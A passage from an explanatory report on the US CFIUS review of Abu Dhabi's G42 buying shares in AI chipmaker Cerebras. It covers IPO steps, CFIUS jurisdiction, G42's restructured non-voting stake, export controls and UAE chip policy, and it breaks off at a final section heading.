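# The US national-security review of G42's stake in Cerebras and the delayed IPO

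## The two companies and how US foreign-investment review works

Cerebras Systems, a California company that makes chips for artificial intelligence, filed for an initial public offering in September 2024. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led body that reviews foreign investments for national-security risk, was then examining a plan by the Abu Dhabi company G42, Cerebras's largest customer, to buy more Cerebras shares. Cerebras never set terms for the offering and withdrew the filing in October 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). It went public in May 2026, more than a year after announcing that the review had ended.

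### Cerebras and G42

Cerebras was founded in 2016 and earned its first revenue in 2019. Chip factories normally print many copies of a processor on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut it into separate chips. Cerebras makes one processor from the entire wafer. According to its final prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), the founders reasoned that AI work consists largely of moving data between memory and computing cores, and that data moves thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips.

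The current version, the WSE-3, has 4 trillion transistors on 46,225 square millimeters of silicon. Cerebras compares it with the B200 from Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips. The B200 has 208 billion transistors on about 1,600 square millimeters, so the WSE-3 is about 29 times as large. Cerebras advertises a ratio of 58 to 1 because it counts only one of the two pieces of silicon in the Nvidia package. Customers can buy the machines and install them in their own buildings, or rent computing time on them through a cloud service.

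The trade press described Cerebras as a rival to Nvidia, as in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia rival Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2024), but it was a very small one. In the *Prospectus Summary* of its 2024 filing, Cerebras reported revenue of $24.6 million for 2022, $78.7 million for 2023, and $136.4 million for the first half of 2024. It also reported a net loss of $127.2 million for 2023 and acknowledged that a substantial portion of its business depended on "one primary customer".

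That customer was G42 (Group 42 Holding), which accounted for 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024, or roughly $247 million of $290 million. G42 is an AI and cloud-computing group whose subsidiaries run data centers, develop AI models and work in health care. It has close ties to the Emirati state. Its chairman at the time of the deal was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the country's president, and its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. In 2025 G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell to 24%, but another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, supplied 62%. Cerebras describes the university and G42 as related parties, an accounting term for organizations whose ties are close enough that investors should know about them.

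### The steps of an IPO

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the process, and Cerebras's two attempts show each step.

The company first sends the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, the S-1, so that it can answer the regulator's comments privately. Cerebras (2024) announced on 31 July 2024 that it had done this. The company then files the S-1 publicly. This version contains the prospectus, which covers the company's accounts, its major customers and shareholders, and a long list of risks. Cerebras published its first one on 30 September 2024. The filing usually lacks a price at this stage, and Cerebras gave neither a number of shares nor a price range. SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company hoped to raise between $750 million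 and $1 billion.

The first IPO attempt got no further. The public stage of the second began with a new S-1, which Cerebras (2026) announced on 17 April 2026. A company like Cerebras must wait at least 15 days after the public filing before starting its roadshow, the meetings in which managers and their banks present the shares to large investors. Cerebras (2026) opened its roadshow on 4 May, offering 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. Investors' orders during the roadshow guide the final price, which the company and its banks set once the SEC is ready to declare the registration statement effective. Cerebras settled on 30 million shares at $185 each, a total of $5.55 billion, in a prospectus dated 13 May.

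None of these steps requires approval from CFIUS, which has authority over individual transactions by foreign investors. Cerebras ran into difficulty because it had one such transaction pending when it wanted to sell shares to the public.

### How a CFIUS case runs

The Secretary of the Treasury chairs CFIUS. Its other eight members are the heads of the State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and Justice departments, the US Trade Representative, and the director of the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but supplies a threat analysis for each case.

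An executive order created CFIUS in 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) traces how its legal powers grew. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, largely out of concern over Japanese purchases of defense-related firms. It established the committee itself in statute in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy operations at six American ports. The law covered only foreign control of a US business until 2018, when the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act added certain minority stakes.

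A case normally begins with a voluntary notice, a detailed filing in which the parties to a deal ask CFIUS to review it. They can instead file a shorter declaration, which CFIUS responds to within 30 days, though it may respond by requesting a full notice. *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists two situations in which parties must file. The first is when an investor at least 49% held by a foreign government acquires 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive US business. The second is when the US business makes a critical technology that it would need a US license to export to the investor. Both requirements apply only to deals within CFIUS's jurisdiction.

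Most other parties who file do so to get what lawyers call a safe harbor, which means that once CFIUS has cleared a deal, the government can reopen it only in narrow circumstances. A deal that nobody reported to CFIUS stays open to review indefinitely, and the President can order the investor to sell years later. The filing fee is modest by comparison, at $150,000 for a transaction between $250 million and $750 million, the bracket that would include G42's $335 million purchase.

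CFIUS reviews follow a published timetable. Treasury staff check that the notice is complete and circulate it to the member agencies, and a review of up to 45 days begins on the next business day. If concerns remain, or if a foreign government controls the buyer, CFIUS can open an investigation of up to 45 more days. The chair may add 15 days in "extraordinary circumstances". *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits these to a force majeure event or a need to protect national security. A case that reaches the President then gets another 15 days, which brings the maximum to about 120 days.

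In practice, the process can take longer than 120 days. The parties must submit a draft before the formal notice, and days or weeks pass before CFIUS accepts the final version. More important, they can withdraw a notice and refile it, sometimes at CFIUS's suggestion. Under *Withdrawal of notices* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a resubmitted notice counts as a new one, so the clock restarts. According to Latham & Watkins, the notice process usually takes three to six months.

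There are five ways for a case to end:

| Ending | What happens | Safe harbor? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | CFIUS finds no unresolved risk, or finds that other laws can deal with it | Yes |
| Clearance with mitigation | The parties accept binding conditions | Yes |
| Withdrawal | The parties pull the notice with CFIUS's consent, then refile or give up the deal | No |
| No jurisdiction | CFIUS tells the parties in writing that the deal is not one it can review | Yes |
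| Referral | The President allows or blocks the deal | Yes, if the President declines to act |

Mitigation can mean appointing a security officer whom CFIUS approves or, for AI companies, limiting who may see information about the technology, according to *Understanding CFIUS and Recent Regulations*, an October 2024 briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. CFIUS has to judge a deal's risks before clearing it, but it can find that a deal is outside its jurisdiction without judging them. The two outcomes are easy to confuse because *Finality of actions under section 721*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives both the same protection.

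In 2024, CFIUS received 209 notices and opened 116 investigations. Parties withdrew 49 notices during an investigation, and most of those parties refiled. CFIUS imposed mitigation in 25 cases, and in seven the parties abandoned the deal because they could not satisfy the committee or would not accept its terms. Presidential blocks are rare. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 since 1990, four involving semiconductor companies and none involving a buyer from the Gulf. To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might impair national security, and must find that no other law offers an adequate remedy.

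CFIUS will not confirm whether anyone has filed a notice, how far a case has progressed or how it ended, even after the parties have withdrawn, and outsiders cannot obtain the documents through freedom-of-information requests. The companies may discuss a review publicly, and a company preparing an IPO has little choice, since it must tell prospective shareholders about material risks. Nearly all of what the public knows about the review of G42's stake in Cerebras therefore comes from Cerebras.

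### Which investments CFIUS can review

Leaving aside real estate, which has rules of its own, a foreign investment falls within CFIUS's jurisdiction if it meets either of two tests.

The older test is foreign control. *Control*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as the power, "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised", to decide important matters at a company, such as selling its main assets, closing a factory, entering or ending significant contracts, choosing senior managers and setting policy on secret technical information. The power can come from shares, board seats, contracts or any other means, so no fixed percentage determines control. In one official example, an investor with 7% of the votes has control because it can terminate the company's significant contracts. In another, an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections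 does not have control. The test doesn't cover a stake of 10% or less of the votes held purely as a passive investment.

The newer test, from the 2018 act, covers investors who control nothing. *Covered investment*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a sensitive US business, which the Code of Federal Regulations calls a "TID U.S. business" after technology, infrastructure and data. A company qualifies if it designs or makes even one critical technology, a category that takes in many export-controlled goods. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of these:

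- access to material nonpublic technical information, which for a chip maker means unpublished knowledge that the Code of Federal Regulations treats as necessary to design, make or test a critical technology;
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings, or a right to nominate a director;
- a part in substantive decisions about critical technologies, infrastructure or sensitive personal data, other than by voting shares.

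Investors with close enough ties to Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom are exempt from this second test, but ties to the United Arab Emirates do not qualify.

Suppose an Emirati fund buys 5% of an American company that makes export-controlled AI chips, and the contract lets the fund send an observer to board meetings. The fund has no control because the observer cannot vote, but the purchase is still a covered investment because observer rights are enough by themselves. The Code of Federal Regulations includes an almost identical case among its examples under *Transactions that are covered control transactions* and the sections after it, in which a foreign company buys a non-controlling 4% stake in a maker of critical technology and gains the right to send an observer to its board meetings.

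Now suppose the same fund pays the same amount for the same 5% stake, but the shares carry no votes and the contract gives it no board observer, no technical information and no part in decisions. The fund has no control and none of the listed rights, so CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the purchase. If the fund later buys more shares that come with a board seat, that second purchase is a covered investment.

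Latham & Watkins warns that the boundaries of CFIUS's jurisdiction are often ambiguous. Because CFIUS decides on its own jurisdiction in the first instance and courts give it great deference, the firm advises parties to assume that close questions will go in the committee's favor. One such question arises when an investor is also a major customer, since its engineers may learn a good deal about a product through the supply contract alone.

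### Chip sales and export controls

The regulations treat buying a company's chips differently from buying its shares. In one example, which resembles G42's commercial position fairly closely, a foreign company contracts to buy an American manufacturer's annual output of armored personnel carriers for years ahead. Absent other facts, that contract is not a covered control transaction, no matter how much the manufacturer comes to depend on its customer.

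Sales abroad fall instead under export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls for advanced chips and decides whether a seller needs a license to send a given chip to a given country and buyer. BIS and CFIUS follow separate procedures. CFIUS advises companies that the export process may take longer than its own and that they may wish to start it first.

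CFIUS review and export controls overlap. The Commerce Department has a seat on CFIUS, and the export-control lists largely determine which companies count as makers of critical technology. CFIUS also asks parties whether they already have a customer relationship, because that relationship can affect the risk of an investment, though it does not make the investment reviewable. Since the committee may act only where other laws fall short, it can clear an investor's shares while BIS still withholds a license for the chips the same investor wants to buy.

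## What G42 bought, and how its stake was restructured

When G42 agreed in May 2024 to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, it was already buying most of what Cerebras sold. That month it also signed a supply contract worth more than four times as much as the shares. Under the share agreement, it could acquire more stock if it ordered still more computers.

### G42 as a customer

G42 became a major Cerebras customer within a few months. It bought some cloud computing services in the second quarter of 2023. That September, it signed a framework agreement for hardware and ordered its first cluster, a group of Cerebras machines that work as one computer. It ordered two more clusters before the end of the year. Cerebras reported the resulting revenue in its 2024 S-1. The last column below is the total minus G42's purchases.

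| Period | Total revenue | From G42 | G42's share | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $8.7 million | $3.7 million | 43% | $5.0 million |
| All of 2023 | $78.7 million | $65.1 million | 83% | $13.6 million |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | $119.1 million | 87% | $17.3 million |

Sales to other customers more than tripled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, but from such a small base that G42's share of Cerebras's revenue still doubled. In the first half of 2024, G42 accounted for 97% of hardware revenue and 56% of services revenue.

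In a much larger contract in May 2024, G42 committed to buy about $1.43 billion of computing systems, installation and support, roughly 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue. In return, Cerebras made pricing commitments through the end of 2025. G42 had to prepay the full amount before 28 February 2025 and issue binding purchase orders for it.

Under the contract, the $1.43 billion could include purchases by other buyers that G42 brought in. Those buyers would pay G42 or its affiliates to run the machines in buildings that they leased. In September 2024 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence took on $350 million of the commitment and paid that amount up front. A $178.7 million order that G42 had placed in July also counted toward the total. When Cerebras published the S-1, it had reported no orders for the remaining $900 million or so.

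According to The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*, the $1.43 billion was for building the rest of Condor Galaxy, the AI supercomputers that Cerebras was supplying to G42. Cerebras did not name Condor Galaxy when it described the contract in its S-1, but it confirmed elsewhere in the filing that G42 owned the Condor Galaxy cloud and that Cerebras sold computing time through it.

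G42 also financed production. In May 2024, under a letter signed in April, it paid Cerebras $300 million in advance so that Cerebras could pay the suppliers who make its hardware. In exchange, G42 got access to a significant part of Cerebras's early production. Largely because of the prepayment, Cerebras's operations brought in $311.8 million of cash in the first half of 2024, even though the company lost $66.6 million.

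If G42 did not place the orders it intended to, Cerebras would have to return any of the money it had not yet paid to suppliers, and G42 would take over the rights to the parts Cerebras had already bought. Cerebras warned in the *Risk Factors* section of its S-1 that it might not have enough cash to repay customers' advances on demand.

G42 also got a volume discount. Cerebras's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, fell from 50.5% in the first half of 2023 to 41.1% a year later. Cerebras attributed most of the fall to a shift from services toward hardware, which has lower margins. It also said that it had given G42 a larger discount in exchange for a big fixed-price order, and that cheaper components had partly offset this. It did not disclose the size of the discount.

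### G42 as a shareholder

G42 first invested in Cerebras in November 2021, when it paid $40.0 million for about 1.44 million preferred shares at $27.74 each. These shares, which would convert into common shares at the IPO, gave G42 about 1% of the company.

The 2024 agreement was for far more shares at a lower price. G42 agreed to buy 22,851,296 preferred shares at $14.66:

22,851,296 × $14.66 = $334,999,999.36

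Cerebras rounds this to $335.0 million. The price of $14.66 a share was 47% below what G42 had paid in 2021. Other investors paid the same price for $40.0 million of shares in July and August 2024, so it was not a special concession to G42.

Cerebras left G42's percentage ownership blank in the S-1, but other figures in the filing allow a rough estimate. Cerebras had an average of about 47 million common shares outstanding in the first half of 2024, and its existing preferred shares were due to convert into about 83 million more. With the new shares, G42 would have held 24.3 million out of roughly 153 million, or about 16%, before counting shares sold in the IPO or owed to employees. The largest other investor in the S-1's list of major shareholders, the venture firm Foundation Capital, had 15.3 million.

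G42 held its 2021 stake through one Abu Dhabi holding company and was to make the planned purchase through another. Cerebras identified Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, as the ultimate beneficial owner of both holdings, with sole power to vote or sell the shares.

Alpha Wave, an existing shareholder that also had Abu Dhabi connections, committed $45.0 million for 3,069,577 shares in the same round and completed the purchase in September 2024. Its main office is in New York, but the fund that bought the shares is run by a joint venture, and one of the venture's two partners is Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Alpha Wave's shares carried voting rights, and Cerebras mentioned no CFIUS condition on the purchase. Cerebras named Richard Gerson, the chairman of Alpha Wave's New York business, as the person who might be considered to control the shares. Gerson's role could explain why Alpha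 Wave's terms differed from G42's, though Cerebras gave no reason.

### The G42 option

The share agreement also let G42 earn the right to buy more stock, called the G42 option, by ordering more computers. To earn it, G42, or buyers acting at its direction, had to place a single order of more than $500 million. Orders under the $1.43 billion contract did not count, and the orders that did count had to total less than $5 billion. The offer would lapse if G42 had not met the threshold by 31 December 2025.

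G42 could then spend an amount equal to 10% of the order on shares, at 17.5% below a reference price. After an IPO, the reference price was the average closing price over the 30 days before G42 met the threshold. Before an IPO, it was the price in Cerebras's latest arm's-length sale of preferred shares, leaving out the 2024 round. The maximum number of shares was therefore:

(10% × value of the order) ÷ (82.5% × reference price)

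Suppose G42 had ordered $1 billion of computers after an IPO, when the shares averaged $20. It could have spent $100 million on about 6.1 million shares at $16.50 each, and they would have had a market value of $121 million. The $21 million gain is about 2.1% of the order, and that percentage would be the same at any reference price. The option therefore worked like a small rebate in stock. It would have been worth more if the shares rose after G42 met the threshold, because G42's price would have stayed the same.

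The rebate was small, but G42 could have bought a large additional stake. An order just above $500 million would have let it invest about $50 million more. Orders approaching $5 billion would have let it invest almost $500 million, more than the original purchase.

### From voting to non-voting shares

Cerebras described the G42 share purchase in a confidential draft of its S-1 and again in the public version of 30 September 2024. The parties amended the purchase agreement earlier that September, after the confidential draft but before the public version.

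| Term | Confidential draft | Public S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What G42 buys | Voting preferred shares | Non-voting preferred shares, or Class N shares if it buys after the IPO |
| CFIUS approval | A condition of the purchase | No such condition reported; Cerebras believes CFIUS has no jurisdiction |
| Key date | If approval has not come by 28 February 2025, G42 gets non-voting "Alternative Securities" | G42 must buy by 15 April 2025 |
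| How G42 can get votes | Convert the Alternative Securities, once CFIUS approves | Convert the Class N shares, from 31 July 2025 |
| If the government blocks the non-voting purchase | The companies seek a "suitable economic solution" | The same |

The amendment made non-voting shares, which had been the backup plan in the draft, the main plan. The companies therefore no longer had to wait for CFIUS before completing the purchase, provided they were right that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over it.

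The amendment also changed how G42 could obtain votes later. Under the draft, G42 could convert its non-voting shares into voting ones only after CFIUS approval. In the public version, Cerebras reported that the holder of a Class N share can exchange it for one ordinary voting share at any time, but that G42 had agreed not to do so before 31 July 2025. G42 thus gave up its votes at the start but, as Cerebras described the terms, no longer needed CFIUS's approval to obtain them later.

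Under both versions, if CFIUS or the President blocked the non-voting purchase, the two companies would try in good faith to arrange for G42 to pay and receive what it would have as a shareholder. A cash payment linked to Cerebras's share price might have achieved this, but Cerebras told investors that the companies had not discussed what form the arrangement would take and might never agree on one. IPO investors would therefore have taken on a possible cost of unknown size. The commitment would end once G42 completed its purchase.

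### The argument over jurisdiction

Cerebras wrote that it believed CFIUS had no jurisdiction over G42's purchase of non-voting shares "in this case". NBC Miami reported a broader claim, that the companies did not believe CFIUS had jurisdiction over sales of non-voting securities. The narrower claim is easier to defend because voting rights alone do not decide either CFIUS's test for foreign control or its test for smaller stakes in sensitive businesses.

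The companies had a reasonable case that G42 did not control Cerebras. Without votes, G42 could not help elect directors or approve a merger. Cerebras's seven directors in September 2024 were the chief executive, three venture investors and three former technology executives, and none represented G42. Cerebras reported no right for G42 to appoint a director, and it expected no shareholder to have special rights over board seats after the IPO.

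G42 kept the other usual rights of a shareholder. In its May prospectus, Cerebras (2026) described Class N shares as having the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except for voting and conversion. G42 would also have had the same registration rights as other large investors, which let them require Cerebras to register their shares with the SEC for public sale. These rights concern money and the ability to sell, so they do little to bring the purchase within CFIUS's jurisdiction.

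The right to convert is harder to dismiss, because unused powers count toward control and G42 could have acquired votes on request from the end of July 2025, only three and a half months after the purchase deadline. CFIUS could reasonably have assessed the stake as if it had already been converted. About 16% of the votes would not have amounted to control by itself, but it would have been too much for the exemption that covers passive stakes of 10% or less.

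Removing the votes had even less effect under the test for smaller stakes, which an investor can meet without any votes. If the original agreement gave G42 board access or sensitive technical information, the companies would have had to remove those rights too to put the purchase outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. If it gave G42 no such rights, this test did not cover the voting version either. The companies filed a notice for that version, but this does not show which was true, because many parties file only for the safe harbor.

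The largest uncertainty is what G42 learned as a customer. It owned Cerebras machines and expected to oversee the operation of machines that other buyers ordered under the $1.43 billion contract. Operating a computer does not normally reveal how to design or manufacture its chip, which is the kind of knowledge the regulations protect. But Cerebras said it worked closely with customers to shape its future products, and G42 was its largest customer. The companies could argue that any access to such knowledge came from the supply contracts and not from the shares, but this argument is weaker than it would be for an ordinary customer, because G42 signed the main supply contract and the share agreement in the same month and the option tied new shares to new orders.

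G42 also had commercial influence over Cerebras. It supplied 87% of revenue and could demand the return of unspent advances, so Cerebras's managers had strong reasons to keep it satisfied. A large supply contract does not by itself give the buyer control, but G42 was also about to become the largest shareholder.

Misjudging whether CFIUS had jurisdiction could have had legal consequences. If it had jurisdiction, the companies were probably required to file, because Cerebras needed an export license to send its systems to G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

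Cerebras warned investors that CFIUS might still claim jurisdiction over the purchase. It said the G42 option might also need CFIUS approval, even though that option, too, was now only for non-voting shares.

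## Why Gulf access to US AI chips worried Washington

In two letters in 2024, members of Congress argued that American technology held by G42 could end up helping China, whose access to advanced AI chips the United States was trying to restrict. Neither letter mentioned Cerebras, and CFIUS has never said what, if anything, worried it about G42's purchase of Cerebras shares, so any connection between the letters and the purchase is an inference.

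### G42's ties to China

The Chinese company Huawei used to supply servers and other equipment for G42's data centers, according to Fortune (2023). The US government had blacklisted Huawei over alleged ties to the Chinese state, which Huawei denies. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pressed G42 to break with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao.

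Xiao said two days later that he had not "finished reading" the *New York Times* article (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). Talal Al Kaissi, another G42 executive, told the *Times* that the company complied with all regulations and was working with Microsoft to replace its older infrastructure, including Chinese hardware. In December, Xiao announced that G42 would stop buying from Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the *Financial Times*, as *Fortune* reported.

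In a letter of 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House committee on China, told the Commerce Secretary that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He said it still had active relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genetics company. He asked the department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies generally need a license to supply. He cited press reports for some of his allegations, but outsiders cannot check others because he based them on documents he neither named nor quoted.

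On 11 January, G42 denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government". It said a worldwide network of partnerships was standard practice for a technology company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). The next month Xiao told Bloomberg (2024) that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China. Gallagher welcomed the sale.

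G42's break with China was less complete than it sounded. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, the Abu Dhabi partner in Alpha Wave's investment in Cerebras, had taken over management of G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversaw both G42 and Lunate. G42 referred questions to the fund, which did not respond, and Lunate declined to comment.

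### Microsoft's investment

On 15 April 2024, a month before G42 signed its main contracts with Cerebras, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential technology to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding contract on security and responsible use, which they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement and had drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that the deal let Microsoft audit how G42 used the technology.

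The Biden administration hoped the investment would help it compete with China for influence in poorer countries. Some experts in Washington similarly thought the American lead in chips could draw uncommitted countries, including the UAE, toward the United States, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*.

Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, were warier. Their July 2024 letter to the White House (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024) described a partnership in two phases. Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology during the first, and the second would involve exporting such technology to the UAE. The chairmen wanted the intelligence agencies to assess G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and military before the partnership went further. They alleged that G42 and its affiliates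 still had ties to organizations working to evade US sanctions and export controls, but gave no names.

### Diversion of hardware

The simplest fear was diversion, in which an approved buyer passes controlled chips to a forbidden one. Gallagher wrote that American hardware sold to G42 was "at significant risk for diversion" to its affiliates in China. He gave no example of G42 doing this.

BIS has direct authority over these exports because it licenses them. In October 2023 it updated its license requirements for exporting advanced chips to a group of countries that then included the UAE. Cerebras reported in *Risk Factors* that it had obtained a license to send its CS-2 systems to G42 there. Cerebras first shipped the CS-2 in 2021 and introduced the newer CS-3 in 2024.

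When Cerebras filed for its IPO, it had not needed an export license for any sale to G42, because every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or due to go there. The plan had changed since Cerebras (2021) announced the partnership, when it expected G42 to install CS-2 systems to serve customers in the Middle East.

In Semafor's *G42's US compute 4x higher than in the UAE* (2024), Al Kaissi said G42 had 21 exaflops of computing power in California, Texas and Minnesota, mostly in the Condor Galaxy supercomputers, and five exaflops in the UAE. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) G42 had even trained Jais, its Arabic language model, in the United States.

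The case that Cerebras's sales created a diversion risk is much weaker because the machines were in American data centers. To divert one, somebody would have to remove it and ship it abroad without a license. Owning Cerebras shares would not have made that easier for G42, so the risk gave CFIUS little reason to object to the purchase.

### Remote access

A customer in China can send data to a computer in California, train a model there and download the result without possessing a chip. Gallagher warned that Huawei could get around export controls in this way by using cloud computing services through G42.

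Condor Galaxy attracted the same suspicion. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2023 that the CIA was concerned that Chinese organizations could use the network to train AI. Of the publicly reported official concerns about G42, this one relates most directly to Cerebras's own business, but the report offers no evidence that Chinese organizations had used the network this way.

The companies' replies were only partly reassuring. Xiao told Fortune that G42 kept its partners' data safe, but acknowledged that once data or models reach a client, "you don't have that type of control anymore". Cerebras said it believed its cloud services complied with export law and that it had controls to prevent unauthorized dealings with embargoed or sanctioned countries. It did not describe those controls or say which countries they covered. Cerebras could screen customers who bought computing time from it,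 but G42 owned the machines and could presumably admit its own users.

BIS had less power over remote use than over shipments. In January 2024 it proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule would also have required some providers to report when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It was still a proposal when Cerebras filed its S-1. In January 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) still listed remote cloud services among the ways China got access to American chips.

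If CFIUS had jurisdiction over the share purchase, it might have cleared the deal on condition that G42 restrict or report who used its computers. But CFIUS can impose conditions only for risks that arise from the investment, and G42 could use the computers whether or not it bought more of Cerebras.

### Leakage of know-how

China could also gain from learning how Cerebras designs and makes its chips. In its summary of Gallagher's letter, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the House China committee said American companies working with G42 were susceptible to intellectual property theft. McCaul and Moolenaar asked the intelligence agencies to consider "intangibles such as research and engineering advancements" as well as hardware.

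Gallagher's evidence on this point mostly concerned university ties. He wrote that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, where Xiao held a leadership post, had extensive relationships with Chinese universities subject to US export controls as military end users. He urged BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using their academic partnerships to transfer technology illegally, but his request does not prove that they were. The university, also a Cerebras customer, had worked with G42 and Cerebras to develop the language model Jais. The project shows that the three cooperated closely, although training a language model does not require knowing how to design the chip.

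Both BIS and CFIUS can act against this kind of leakage. BIS controls technical information as well as equipment, and sharing controlled information with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. CFIUS can act when an investment brings access to such information. Leakage is the feared harm that a share purchase could most plausibly worsen, because an investor may receive information that a customer would not. Whether G42's agreement gave it access to such information is not public.

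### Dependence on one buyer

G42's commercial influence over Cerebras created a risk unrelated to China, because G42's chairman was also the UAE's national security adviser. Neither congressional letter raised this concern. The evidence that Cerebras depended on G42 is still stronger than the evidence for any of the fears about China, because it comes from Cerebras's own accounts. There is no public evidence that G42 used its influence over Cerebras for political ends.

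Semafor pointed out in 2024 that G42 and Cerebras depended on each other. US officials were then considering caps on chip exports to the Gulf, so G42 needed its American computers. But G42 was also making deals with the chip companies AMD and Qualcomm, and Al Kaissi said it could be "agnostic" about whose chips it bought. Cerebras had no comparable alternative to G42. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, later conceded to Semafor that G42's share of revenue was "a lot", but said the AI industry lends itself to large buyers and that Cerebras would find others.

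Neither BIS nor CFIUS regulates this kind of dependence directly. BIS could refuse to license exports to G42, but that would not affect machines in the United States, and CFIUS can consider a customer's influence only when it reviews an investment. G42's attempt to buy shares may therefore have been the government's best chance to examine the existing relationship between G42 and Cerebras.

### Chip policy for the UAE since 2025

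Washington made its largest changes to chip policy for the UAE after CFIUS had finished reviewing G42's share purchase, so those changes cannot explain the outcome of that review. On 13 May 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Biden administration's planned worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The United States and the UAE agreed that month to cooperate on AI. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that G42 stood to buy computing power equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips over the life of the deal.

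In November 2025 the US government cleared G42 to receive 35,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300-class systems, TNW reports. G42 was building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. G42 said in a press release (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*) that the approval would also support its work with other American companies, including Cerebras. A month earlier, Feldman told Federico Maccioni of Reuters he was "very confident" he would see big clusters of Cerebras equipment in the UAE. Sending that equipment abroad would make diversion a more serious concern for Cerebras.

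G42 accepted closer supervision as its access to US chips grew. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for its clusters in the UAE, which American officials could use to check that nobody was gaining access to the clusters in violation of export rules. As Helberg described it, the system addressed remote access in the UAE but did not cover G42's machines in the United States. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its ties to China.

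Democrats at the hearing questioned the reasons for the approvals. They pointed out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, shortly before the president returned to office. Helberg denied any connection, and TNW notes that nobody has found improper conduct.

BIS went further in July 2026 with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on the 10th. It moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries, citing military cooperation that included Emirati help during a US operation against Iran. It still requires licenses for advanced chips going to the UAE, but it exempts three kinds of recipients:

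- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.

Under the BIS exemption, Cerebras can send machines to G42 in the UAE without a license. BIS did not name the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, so shipments to the university in the UAE would still need a license unless it qualifies as a government agency. The exemption does not lift BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted users, and G42 could not lawfully use it to supply Huawei.

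The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote that if the two had not become "U.S. companies" by then, they would have to apply to keep their approved status. The American companies on the list have no such deadline.

G42 appears to be considering a change of ownership in response. In July, Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was thinking of selling some shares to American investors. In September, according to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and said that G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions.

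If a sale gave Americans real control of G42, CFIUS might also stop treating the company's future purchases of Cerebras shares as foreign investments. A majority of G42's shares might not be enough, because CFIUS would look at whether Sheikh Tahnoon or the Emirati state kept control by other means.

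## How the review held up the listing, and what followed clearance

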